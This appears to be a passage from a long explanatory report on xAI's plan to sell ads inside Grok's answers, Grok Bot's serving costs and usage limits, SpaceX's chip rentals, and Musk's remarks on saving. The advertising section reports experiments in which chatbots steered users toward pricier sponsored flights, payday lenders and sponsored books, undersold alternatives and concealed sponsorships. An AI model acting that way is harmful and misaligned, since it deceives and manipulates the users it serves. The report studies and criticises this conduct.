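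Grok may also put advertisers off. Morris questioned whether companies would want their brands near it, because a month before the pitch it had made anti-Semitic comments and mentioned Hitler in response to a question about floods in Texas. Engadget pointed out that some advertisers already found X too toxic, and that in May 2025 Grok had repeated claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In November 2026 two Democratic attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's ability to create sexualized images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). Paying for a place in Grok's reply would put a brand closer to what Grok writes than an ad in X's feed does.

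In the plan's defense, ads in answers are a new product that X could sell to companies that never wanted space in the feed. OpenAI quickly found many advertisers for ChatGPT. But in its headline, EMARKETER claims only that Grok ads won't be enough on their own, which is hard to dispute.

### What users could gain

The strongest argument for ads is that someone has to pay for each answer, and most people won't. Jason Snyder, a lawyer for the NAI, an advertising-industry body, argues in *Advertising in AI Chatbots* that subscriptions and business licenses may not be enough to keep chatbots widely affordable. Many users seem to accept ads in exchange for free access. In *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), free users preferred a chatbot with ads, while paying subscribers preferred to keep subscribing.

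Ads can also be useful. People tell a chatbot what they need in more detail than they would type into a search engine, so it should be easier to show them relevant ads.

In a small survey of 48 people conducted in April 2025 for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, 64.6% called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable. Their most common worry was whether they could trust the answers. The survey came before ChatGPT had ads, and people often put up with ads they say they dislike. But even if users tolerate the ads, free access is less useful to them if the answers get worse.

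### Whether payment bends the answer

Two days after Musk's pitch, Morris wrote that letting companies into the replies could make Grok's responses questionable. Musk had just told the same advertisers that Grok was the most accurate AI in the world, yet he was offering to sell them influence over its answers.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what models do when a sponsor's interests conflict with a customer's. They had 23 models, including several versions of Grok, act as a travel-booking assistant. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, encouraged the model to favor certain airlines but didn't require it. When a customer asked for a flight, the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and customer background,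 and chose the sponsors at random so that no airline's reputation would skew the results.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, one of the highest rates. GPT-5.1 did so in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%.

In a second experiment, the customer asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the sponsored alternative every time, and about 95% of the time it described that flight more favorably than the one the customer wanted. But it never hid the price, and it concealed the sponsorship in a little over a third of cases, compared with an average of 65% for all the models.

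The researchers found no false statements about either flight. An older study, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), found that telling models to serve ads lowered their scores by only about 2% on some standard tests. Advertising may therefore do little harm to accuracy as AI companies usually measure it, but a customer who is told only correct facts about a $1,400 flight can still end up paying twice the price of the other flight.

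The most troubling result concerned payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. The user was short of money, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models whose results the researchers charted, including Grok 4.1 Fast, suggested the lenders at least 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did.

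Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on twelve models and got broadly similar results. Ten models with freely available weights chose the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average and promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials. GPT-4o picked the sponsored flight much less often than in the original study, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI had adjusted the model in between. They didn't retest Grok, and Grok 4.1 Fast's rate may not hold for Grok 4.7 either.

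xAI could reply that these models were following a hint to favor sponsors, and that it could tell Grok to put the user first. Wu and colleagues tried such an instruction. Most models moved toward the customer's interest, though many stopped well short of it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini went the wrong way, and often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when the prompt told them to serve only the customer.

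The auction could also keep out ads that make an answer worse. In the design in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, each advertiser must reach a minimum bid:

**minimum bid = threshold based on the value of the unpaid answer ÷ relevance of the ad**

Suppose an ad qualifies when its bid multiplied by its relevance is at least $1. An ad for a sump pump with a relevance of 0.5 needs a bid of $2, and one for a swimming-pool pump with a relevance of 0.1 needs $10. This favors useful ads, but a pool-pump maker that bids $12 still qualifies. The design counts the benefit to advertisers as well as the quality of the answer, so a large enough benefit to the advertiser can outweigh a loss to the user.

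The best answer to Morris's objection is simply to keep ads below the reply, as OpenAI does. But xAI would then have to give up the paid suggestions that Musk proposed.

The experiments also weaken the argument about free access. Wu and colleagues point out that a chatbot may be much less useful with ads than without them. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the expensive, sponsored flight to 80% of poorer customers, the people who most need a free chatbot. When such customers couldn't afford either flight, the reasoning version recommended the expensive one 93% of the time.

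### Whether users would notice

Engadget's question about labels is still unanswered. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment that suggests why the question matters. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to each pick a book from a catalog of 5,495 titles, using either a search engine or a chatbot, and the participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers had randomly marked one book in five as sponsored and promoted those books in different ways.

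The last column shows what share of the books that participants named as promoted really were. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first, no label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
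| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People were bad at spotting promotion in both chat and search results. They bought hardly more sponsored books from a chatbot that only listed them first than from the search engine, but many more when the model was told to persuade them. It therefore matters a great deal whether xAI tells Grok to mention a sponsor's product or to persuade users to buy it.

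Labels roughly doubled the accuracy score, but only to 35%. That figure may understate how many people noticed the labels, because the researchers asked whether the chatbot had been biased, and someone can notice the word "Sponsored" and still think the advice was fair.

The harm to these readers was limited. When offered a dollar instead of the book, people in every group kept the book at statistically similar rates. After the researchers revealed the promotion, only about 5% of those in the persuasion groups switched from the book to the money. A poor choice of a cheap novel also matters little, and nobody knows whether people would be as easy to steer when choosing a loan or an expensive pump. None of the five models in the study was Grok.

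ChatGPT keeps ads outside its replies, but even there, Snyder found that a link explaining the ads appeared beneath a Volkswagen ad and not beneath a Hilton ad. A label inside Grok's own paragraphs would also need to show where the sponsored part begins and ends.

### Whether a label is enough

*OpenAI's New Business Model*, a January 2026 article about ChatGPT from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that even clear labels would mean little to ordinary users. It credits the point to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter. Users of ChatGPT or Grok can't see the model's training data or how the company has fine-tuned it (trained it further to behave in a certain way), so they can't check whether it has learned to favor one product.

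The book experiment supports this objection. The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels and a warning, a difference that could be due to chance. The labels and warning may still help modestly, especially since the researchers tested the labeled version two weeks after the unlabeled one, on different people.

The chatbots' tactics help explain why labels did so little. The models praised the sponsored book but also undersold the other four, which a label on the sponsored book doesn't disclose. Descriptions of unsponsored books were 55 percentage points more likely to include caveats and warnings, and 42 points more likely to be flat and cursory. These two tactics had the strongest statistical links to people's choices, though the study can't prove that they caused those choices.

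Users also cannot compare the reply with the one they would have received without the ad, as *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* points out. Researchers can come closer to that comparison because they can ask a model the same question hundreds of times. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models, three of them closed to outside inspection. All six argued either side almost equally well on request. But when users said which side they leaned toward and asked for advice, the models steered them toward the side the models themselves favored. The researchers could measure this from the replies alone.

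Outsiders could check whether Grok favors a certain brand of pump, but they would struggle to show that money was the reason, since models also favor some brands when nobody has paid. Researchers usually test models through the API, where SpaceX said in May 2026 that it didn't sell ads. To find sponsored answers, they would need to use Grok's app or X, probably with many accounts, because different people would see different ads.

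Asking for a neutral comparison table is a surprisingly good defense for users. When Maier and colleagues added this request to the customer's message, the ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 1.0% of the time, down from 46.9%, and the two OpenAI models never recommended it. But a user has to suspect a problem before asking for a table, and the table only helps if the model includes the better option. The researchers don't expect comparison shopping to solve the payday-loan problem, and they see safety training as the only remedy for it.

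Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) raises the question of whether a model might also slant its political answers toward a party that had paid the company. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot covertly argued against people's views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up, but those views had barely changed after eight weeks. This result is more reassuring about elections than about shopping, because people choosing among unfamiliar books probably have weaker opinions to begin with, and an ad reaches them just as they decide.

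### What the law requires

In the United States, a sponsored answer would fall under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In a May 2023 post, FTC staff wrote that generative AI output should clearly separate paid content from the rest, and that people should know if an AI product is steering them to something because of a commercial relationship. Staff guidance isn't binding, but the FTC has acted on the same principle. As Wu and colleagues note, it filed a complaint in 2020 over supposedly objective rankings that depended on payment.

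Musk's boast about Grok's accuracy could also create a legal risk. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which a company may be deceiving consumers if it promises its most accurate answer and secretly steers the model away from it (Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*). BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026) explains that the proposal is mainly about political steering and would call for disclosure rather than a ban. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* reports that one of its targets is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. But the same reasoning would apply to a chatbot whose owner calls it the most accurate in the world and quietly sells its recommendations.

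EU law is more specific. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires companies that provide search results to clearly disclose ads and payments for a higher ranking. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to mark every ad, name the advertiser and give the main reasons a user is seeing it. It also bans targeting based on profiles that use sensitive data, such as a person's health or political opinions. These rules plainly cover ads that X shows in its feed. It is less certain that they cover Grok's separate app, because the Digital Services Act defines a platform as a service that stores users' content and spreads it to the public, which a private chat doesn't do.

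### What legislators have asked for

On 22 January 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Musk and the heads of six other technology companies about ads in chatbots. He asked whether xAI planned to include ads or paid recommendations, and whether any commercial deal would influence how it trained its chatbot (Office of Senator Edward Markey, *Urges transparency from OpenAI on its announcement*, 2026). He also asked whether the company would use people's conversations to target ads and whether it would keep ads away from children, and requested answers by 12 February. No reply from xAI appears to be public.

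Whether conversations will be used to target ads is an especially sensitive question for X because of an FTC order over its past ad targeting. In July, Markey and two other senators urged the FTC to reject Musk's request to cancel that order, according to MediaPost's *Senators Urge FTC To Reject Musk Bid To Cancel Ad-Targeting Snafu Order* (2026). Even Snyder, who favors chatbot ads, distinguishes between matching an ad to the current topic and building a lasting profile from what someone has confided.

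Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, has proposed the *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would cover any consumer chatbot with more than 50,000 monthly users, which includes Grok. The operator would have to place a disclosure before or alongside any paid mention, visible without scrolling, and state the nature of the deal. Users could ask whether payment had affected any answer in the conversation, and the company couldn't instruct its chatbot to deny it. A person harmed by a violation could sue for the actual loss or up to $1,000, whichever was greater, and a court could triple the award if the company knowingly broke the law.

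The bill partly addresses the NYU objection. Its disclosure rule also applies when a sponsor has paid to have a competitor left out, or has supplied or funded the system prompt or fine-tuning data. Companies would have to keep a register of all such deals, but it would be internal, so outside researchers still couldn't consult it. The bill also relies heavily on disclosure, which did little to protect the people choosing books.

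The NYU center wants stricter rules, including independent audits and a ban on paid influence over chatbot responses. The ban would allow a labeled ad below Grok's reply but not the paid suggestions that Musk described. Congress is not close to passing either set of rules. Magaziner's bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in late August, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10146 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026) lists no hearings or amendments there.

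## What pays for Grok's chips now: subscriptions, usage limits and rented capacity

xAI has no known income from ads in Grok's answers, so the money for its chips has to come from elsewhere. Subscribers pay a monthly fee, and two of xAI's competitors, Anthropic and Google, pay far more to rent the chips for themselves. Both groups want the same machines. In the autumn of 2026 subscribers were taking up Grok Bot quickly, and Musk said it cost too much to run.

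### Why an agent uses so many more tokens

A chatbot usually reads a question once and writes one reply, while an agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and writes an instruction, such as to open the first invoice in a folder. The virtual computer carries it out and returns the result, which may be several pages of text. The model then rereads the task, along with its earlier instructions and all the results so far, and chooses the next step.

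Each step therefore leaves more to read at the next one. If the model starts with S tokens and every step adds G more, then over n steps:

**tokens read = n × S + G × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2**

Suppose Grok Bot processes a month of invoices in 50 steps. The instructions and the task take up 10,000 tokens. At each step the model rereads the whole record so far, writes 500 tokens and gets 2,500 back, so the record grows by 3,000. Over the 50 steps, the model reads 50 × 10,000 + 3,000 × 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 4,175,000 tokens and writes 25,000. A simple chat answer takes about 2,500 tokens, so the agent uses almost 1,700 times as many.

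The table prices the task at xAI's rates for developers, including the lower rate for text that the model has already read once.

| Part of the task | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text read for the first time | 157,000 | $2.00 | $0.31 |
| Text read again from the cache | 4,018,000 | $0.50 | $2.01 |
| Text written | 25,000 | $6.00 | $0.15 |
| **Total** | **4,200,000** | | **$2.47** |

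For the same money, a developer could buy about 350 simple answers from xAI, or about 100 that each use reasoning and a web search. Without caching, the task would cost $8.50.

A 100-step task would involve nearly four times as much reading as a 50-step one, and its later steps would pass the 200,000-token mark at which xAI doubles its rates. Summarizing the record along the way would save money, but the summary might omit a detail the agent needs later. The estimate leaves out the cost of the virtual computer.

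Users see little of the agent's work because a one-sentence request can start hours of it. Cursor, the coding-software company that SpaceX bought, handles some of Grok Bot's billing. According to Cursor's *Plans and billing* help page, free trials of Grok Bot are limited by agent steps and tokens rather than messages, so a single long task can use up the whole trial.

Software engineers at Tesla, Musk's car company, often used thousands of dollars' worth of AI tokens a week, Electrek reports, and some teams had encouraged this by ranking employees by how much they used. Tesla then required approval for spending more than $200 a week, although beta versions of xAI's products don't count toward the total. Professional programmers are unusually heavy users, but even the new weekly threshold is as much as the most expensive Grok subscription costs per month.

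### What subscribers pay

xAI's *Pricing* page lists four paid plans for individuals, and Grok Bot comes with the upper three. Their allowances are multiples of what the $8 Plus plan provides, so we can compare what subscribers pay for the same amount of use.

| Plan | Monthly price | Usage, with Plus as 1 | Price per unit of usage | Grok Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | $8 | 1 | $8.00 | No |
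| Premium | $30 | 4 | $7.50 | Yes |
| Super | $100 | 15 | $6.67 | Yes |
| Ultra | $200 | 50 | $4.00 | Yes |

The allowance is a weekly pool that subscribers can use for chat, voice, images, video, Cursor's coding tools or the Grok Bot agent, so heavy use of one leaves less for the others. xAI shows subscribers what percentage they have used, but *Grok Bot pricing 2026*, a guide to the August launch by the software vendor eesel AI, found no published figure for the pool's size in tokens or dollars.

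When the pool runs out, subscribers can wait for the weekly reset, move to a bigger plan or pay for more usage. On the current plans, they pay for extra usage from prepaid credit. People still on older Cursor plans can turn on extra usage and pay for it afterwards, up to a monthly limit they set. Spending can go over this limit because an agent that is already working can finish its task.

Subscribers can buy credits for extra usage, starting at $5, but each action costs more with credits than within the weekly allowance, according to xAI's *FAQ*, last updated in July 2026. A subscriber who uses the whole allowance therefore gets a discount on xAI's standard rates, and the table suggests that the heaviest users get the biggest discount.

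Flat fees can still work if most people use much less than they are entitled to, as at a gym. An agent makes that less likely, since it can keep using tokens while its owner sleeps. At developer prices, $30 pays for twelve of the 50-step invoice tasks. A Premium subscriber who ran one every day would use $74 worth of tokens a month, if the weekly pool allowed it.

TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) cites a June analysis that found a similar gap at OpenAI, where full use of a $200 ChatGPT subscription could come to $14,000 at developer prices. This is an extreme case, and OpenAI's developer prices aren't its costs, but it shows how far a flat fee can fall below the developer price of the same usage.

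### When the limits ran out

At the end of October 2026, Grok Bot subscribers began using up their weekly pools much sooner than usual. One of them asked Musk on X for a reset after running out four days early. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’* quotes the user as saying, "Normally I don't even reach 100%."

Musk replied on Sunday 1 November that "the cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue." When someone else complained the same day, he asked whether upgrading to a higher plan would be too expensive.

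An upgrade might not make it easier for xAI to cover its serving costs. Ultra costs 6.7 times as much as Premium and provides 12.5 times the usage. If the subscriber used all of it, xAI would collect $4 per unit of usage instead of $7.50, so the upgrade would only help if much of the new allowance went unused. Moving from Premium to Super is less risky for xAI because the price per unit falls by only 11%.

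Subscribers were angry that nobody had warned them. TechSpot found one who had gone from 56% to 100% of the allowance in an hour, another who said the cap had been cut in half, and a third who calculated that Grok Bot had in effect become three times as expensive. Some said they had hit the limit without giving the agent any heavy work. Many called the change an "indirect rug pull", after the cryptocurrency term for a scheme whose promoters take investors' money and disappear.

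The individual figures are hard to check because subscribers see only a percentage. They can't tell whether xAI made the pool smaller or deducted more of it for each step, and one long task could also have used 44% of a pool in an hour. But many people complained within a few days, and Musk talked about cost in his reply and didn't deny that anything had changed. TechRadar and other outlets took this as confirmation that he had tightened the limits, which is the natural reading. TechSpot couldn't establish whether the change affected every plan or only the cheapest.

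xAI doesn't appear to have restored the old limits since then, or to have published the size of the pool. Cursor's help page offers one way around them: a subscriber can earn a usage reset by inviting a friend to Grok Bot. This brings xAI a potential customer, but it pays for the introduction with the computing time that Musk had just said was too expensive.

### What Grok Bot brings in

Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, told analysts on 20 October that Grok Bot had reached 800,000 paid weekly users earlier that month, twice as many as in September. Osmonbekov reports that businesses were the fastest-growing group. The 800,000 users would pay $24 million a month if they all had the $30 plan, or $160 million if they all had the $200 plan.

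The true figure is probably closer to the bottom of that range, because more people usually buy the cheaper plans. If 80% of users were on Premium, 15% on Super and 5% on Ultra, the total would be about $39 million.

The estimate could be too high or too low. It counts one subscription per user at the full monthly price, ignoring discounts, free seats, app-store fees and any older plans at other prices. It also leaves out prepaid credits and subscribers who didn't use the agent that week. It treats the whole fee as income from Grok Bot, although the $30 also buys chat, video, coding tools and extra features on X. If people would have subscribed anyway, Grok Bot has added costs and almost no revenue.

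Musk gave no figure for the cost or the revenue he was comparing it with. He may have meant that Grok Bot cost more to serve than it brought in, or only that it left too little for training and new chips. If all 800,000 users ran one 50-step task a day, the bill at developer prices would be about $59 million a month, which is more than the Premium fees alone and much less than the Ultra fees. We can't tell from such a wide range whether Grok Bot was losing money on every user, but an ordinary amount of daily work could produce a loss on the cheapest plan.

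The launch terms suggest one reason revenue may have lagged. eesel AI describes a $200 plan in August, while TechSpot gives a starting price of $30 in early November. A lower price brings in more people, but each pays less and can still run the agent all night.

### How many ads one task would need

Musk's original idea was that advertising would pay for the GPUs. The table shows how many ad showings would cover the cost of different jobs, rounded up to whole showings. At a CPM of $25, one showing earns 2.5 cents. At roughly the lowest CPM in the table, $2.60, ChatGPT's ads would match the return on Google's search ads.

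| Job | Cost at developer prices | Showings at a $60 CPM | Showings at a $25 CPM | Showings at a $2.60 CPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple chat answer | $0.007 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Answer with reasoning and search | $0.024 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Agent task with 10 steps | $0.20 | 4 | 9 | 79 |
| Agent task with 50 steps | $2.47 | 42 | 99 | 952 |

An agent task also leaves fewer places to show an ad. Someone who delegates the invoices isn't watching the 50 steps, and may read only a short report at the end. One ad beside that report, at a $25 CPM, would cover about 1% of the task's cost.

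Ads in ordinary chat couldn't easily make up the difference, because at that price, with ads in one of every eight answers, they wouldn't cover the cost of the chat itself.

An agent can complete a purchase, so a commission suits it better than an ad does. If a seller paid a 5% commission on a $50 pump, xAI would earn $2.50, just enough to cover the cost of a 50-step search for the best one. But most of the office work that Grok Bot does for businesses, such as processing invoices, involves no purchase and would earn no commission. Commissions would also give xAI a reason to favor the shops that pay them.

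### Renting the chips to Anthropic and Google

The rental business began with Colossus 1, a data center that xAI struggled to use. SpaceX had trouble connecting it to its other sites because of delays in the links and mismatched chips, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic agreed to rent the data center for $1.25 billion a month.

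SpaceX signed its deal with Anthropic in May 2026 and one with Google in June, and told investors that the two contracts had driven the growth of its AI business in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. Anthropic has since ordered much more capacity and will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the last of it in December, according to *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes a New York Times report. SpaceX's filing lists Google's contract at $920 million a month, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026), but the Times put Google's payments at about $800 million.

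Together, the two contracts would bring in about $4 billion a month. That is at least 25 times what 800,000 Grok Bot users pay in subscriptions, and possibly more than 160 times.

Rent has moved SpaceX's AI division from loss to profit. The division made an operating profit of $431 million in the third quarter, compared with a loss of $1.7 billion a year earlier, as revenue rose from $813 million to $7.56 billion. Revenue nearly tripled in a single quarter and beat analysts' forecast by more than $1 billion, Gerut reports.

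Several outlets, following the Times, have reported that rent now supplies more than half of SpaceX's revenue. Its share in the third quarter must have been below 52%, because the whole AI division brought in 52% of SpaceX's $14.6 billion, and some of that came from advertising, subscriptions and Cursor. Rent should supply more than half once Anthropic pays the full December rate, because the two contracts would then bring in about $12 billion a quarter.

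The division still spends more than it earns. Its capital spending was $16.4 billion in the third quarter, more than twice its revenue. Tunguz, a venture capitalist who analyzed SpaceX's prospectus, puts the division's capital spending for all of 2025 at $12.7 billion. The division can still report a profit because accountants spread the cost of a chip over the years it is used, so most of the $16.4 billion will count against later profits. But SpaceX has to spend the cash now, and analysts expect its total debt to rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029.

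The rental income may not last as long as the debt. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that Anthropic could pay as much as $120.5 billion in total, according to Anthropic's own filings. At $3.1 billion a month, that would take more than three years, which fits the Times's report that the agreements run until about 2029. But Google can end its agreement on 90 days' notice from 2027.

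Anthropic reportedly told analysts that it wouldn't extend its contract beyond the middle of 2027, but Musk says it wants considerably more capacity (Schock, 2026, *Musk: Google soll mehr SpaceX-Rechenleistung wollen*). Musk also says that Google has expressed interest in renting more. If Anthropic stopped in June 2027, seven months at the full rate would have brought in about $22 billion, less than a fifth of the maximum.

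### What it costs to give a GPU to Grok

When tenants want xAI's GPUs, each GPU running Grok Bot costs xAI the rent a tenant would have paid. This opportunity cost doesn't appear as an expense in the accounts, and it can be much larger than the cost of the chip.

Musk told analysts it was "not impossible" that computing equipment would pay for itself in six months in 2027. The effect of that on Grok depends on how long a chip lasts:

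**monthly rent given up ÷ monthly cost of the chip = life of the chip ÷ payback period**

If a GPU costs $50,000, including its share of the building and power equipment, and lasts five years, it costs $833 a month. If rent covers the $50,000 in six months, the rent is $8,333 a month, ten times the monthly cost. A GPU serving Grok Bot would need the entire fees of 278 Premium subscribers or 42 Ultra subscribers to match that. With a payback period of two years, the rent would be $2,083 a month, 2.5 times the monthly cost, and 70 Premium subscribers would be enough. The GPU's price is only an illustration, but the ratios of ten and 2.5 are the same at any price.

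Musk didn't say whether the Grok Bot cost he called unsustainable included lost rent. If it did, the cost could have risen without the agent using more tokens. He also told analysts that companies looking for computing power had "hounded" SpaceX and were renewing contracts at higher rates, which would increase the rent lost.

xAI loses rent by using its own chips only if a tenant would otherwise take them. Companies such as Anthropic rent whole data centers for months or years and probably have no use for a few thousand GPUs that are free between midnight and 6 a.m. Running Grok Bot during those hours costs xAI little more than electricity, and an agent that processes invoices can often wait until night.

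On the October earnings call, Musk said SpaceX aimed to divide its computing power "50-50" between its own products and the customers who rent it. He thought demand might prevent an even split, and that Grok Bot "may end up being what uses most" of the computing power. Twelve days later, he explained to subscribers why they had hit their usage limits.

By late November, Musk seemed to have moved further toward renting out chips. According to the Times, which cited three people familiar with the matter, he told staff that SpaceX was falling behind in AI and that the money each chip earned mattered more than a model's test scores. He said companies that couldn't cover the cost of their chips might go bankrupt or end up renting them out. He reportedly renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group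 Chat*, 2026).

*'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk also warned the engineers that "wasting GPUs" was a firing offense and pushed aside internal projects such as Grok Imagine, which makes pictures and video. Imagine was an obvious choice because ten seconds of its best video costs about as much at developer prices as the 50-step agent task.

SpaceX may still have reason to keep chips for Grok when renting them out would earn more. Renting them to Anthropic and Google helps Grok's competitors, and either company could leave within a year. Subscribers bring in less money, but they don't all leave at once. If both companies did leave, SpaceX would have many idle GPUs and could raise Grok Bot's limits substantially.

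### Muse and Dots

Other companies with personal agents have the same problem, but their prices differ. Meta's Muse is free, while OpenAI offers its Dots only to people who pay at least $100 a month.

| Agent | Cheapest access | Known users | How the company is trying to control the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Bot (xAI) | $30 a month | 800,000 paid weekly users in early October | Tighter usage limits |
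| Muse (Meta) | Free | 10 million since its launch on 8 September | Aims for ten times the computing efficiency within a year |
| Dots (OpenAI) | $100 a month | No public figure | Sends some tasks to a smaller model |

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has told analysts that Muse is costly to run. Meta can cover that cost for a while because it earns tens of billions of dollars a quarter from ads on Facebook and Instagram. This is close to Musk's plan for Grok, but with the ads outside the agent. X's ad business is too small to fund Grok this way. If Grok Bot had 10 million free users and each ran one 50-step task a week, the bill at developer prices would be about $107 million a month, compared with the roughly $122 million a month that X's ads brought in during the second quarter of 2026.

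OpenAI has been almost as frank as Musk. Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, told reporters that Dots are "on the compute heavy side" (Forlini, 2026, *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*). Each Dot has its own cloud computer, and Fry wants Dots to become a constant presence, working in the background. On 3 November, two days after Musk's reply, OpenAI announced that Dots would send some tasks to GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller model than the one that had handled them all. This lowers the cost of each step without reducing subscribers' usage, but the agent may do worse if a hard task goes to the smaller model.

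Fry expects computing to become efficient enough for OpenAI to offer Dots more widely. If xAI achieved the tenfold improvement that Meta is aiming for, the 50-step invoice task would cost about 25 cents, which ten ad showings would cover at $25 per thousand. But Musk told analysts in October that people were using Grok Bot more each week as it became more useful, and ten times as many tasks would cancel out the savings.

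## Musk's claim that AI will make saving pointless

On 29 October 2026, three days before he said Grok Bot cost too much to serve, Musk told X users that AI would soon make everyone rich. He wrote that "saving money for the distant future is pointless" given "the advent of super intelligent abundance." Landymore (2026) reproduces the post in *Elon Musk, Who is Hoarding Nearly a Trillion Dollars, Says Saving Money Is "Pointless"*.

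Musk was replying to a stranger who wasn't too worried about their own questionable financial decisions because they expected a future so prosperous that these would hardly matter, according to VnExpress' *Elon Musk* (2026). His one-line post drew more than 2.8 million views in a day. He had been saying much the same thing all year.

### What he said, and when

The advice on retirement comes from *Moonshots*, a podcast hosted by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. The episode came out on 6 January, but they probably recorded it in December, since Musk calls 2026 "next year". Diamandis asked who would have the money to buy everything the machines produced. Musk replied with a "side recommendation" that people shouldn't worry about "squirreling money away for retirement", because savings would no longer matter in 10 or 20 years, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2026).

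Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, punctuates the remark differently, so that Musk seems to be advising people who will retire in 10 or 20 years. Musk also said that saving would be irrelevant "if any of the things that we've said are true". This condition is too weak, because he had predicted a significant increase in human lifespan earlier in the conversation, and on its own that would make retirement savings more important.

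On 11 March, at Diamandis's Abundance Summit, Musk said, "I think money will stop being relevant at some point in the future." Wallstreetcn's *Elon Musk's latest interview* (2026) covered the conversation on 12 March. Many accounts date it to June, because Diamandis posted a clip then and *Despite his new trillionaire status* (Rogelberg, 2026) described the conversation as recent.

The Washington Times (2026) quotes Musk's post of 17 April, in which he called "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" the best response to unemployment caused by AI. A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, and Musk's version would be large enough to live well on.

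In July, Musk gave his firmest date, telling The Economist that "money won't matter in 2036". Moments later he conceded that "between now and then you'll need money, sure", according to a transcript of the interview.

By September he was less definite. In an interview with the state-owned China Media Group, released on 26 September, he predicted an "age of abundance" in which robots would build you a castle if you wanted one, but said only that it was "not clear to me that money will even matter" (Fore, 2026, *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*). The October post gives no date beyond "the distant future".

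### The argument in steps

Musk has never set out the whole argument in one place, but his remarks fit together as follows.

| Step | What Musk expects | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do most of the work | AI takes over office jobs, then robots take over physical ones | Technology |
| Output grows enormously | An economy ten times as large in ten years | Technology, and how fast people can build factories and power plants |
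| Prices fall, or governments issue money | Output grows faster than the money supply | Economics and government policy |
| Everyone gets a share | Universal high income | Politics |
| Savings add little | No need to save for retirement | True only if everyone gets a share in time |

The first step looks more plausible for office work, where agents such as Grok Bot already process invoices, than for physical work. Musk argues that robots' software, chips and dexterity are all improving exponentially, and that a robot's usefulness is the product of the three. If each doubles, the robot becomes eight times as useful. But one weak factor also limits the product, so a robot with excellent software and poor dexterity still can't fix a pipe.

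Musk said in January that within three years, Optimus robots that are great surgeons would probably outnumber human surgeons. Rogelberg reports several production delays for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. Fore notes that Musk has predicted abundance for years and kept pushing back the date.

Growing tenfold in ten years would require growth of about 26% a year, which has no precedent. In a Bloomberg column answering Musk, republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), the economist Allison Schrager points out that growth averaged just under 2% a year between 1850 and 1929, when railroads, the telegraph and electricity were spreading. At 2%, a tenfold increase takes 116 years. Schrager accepts that AI could be different because it can speed up innovation and even innovate on its own.

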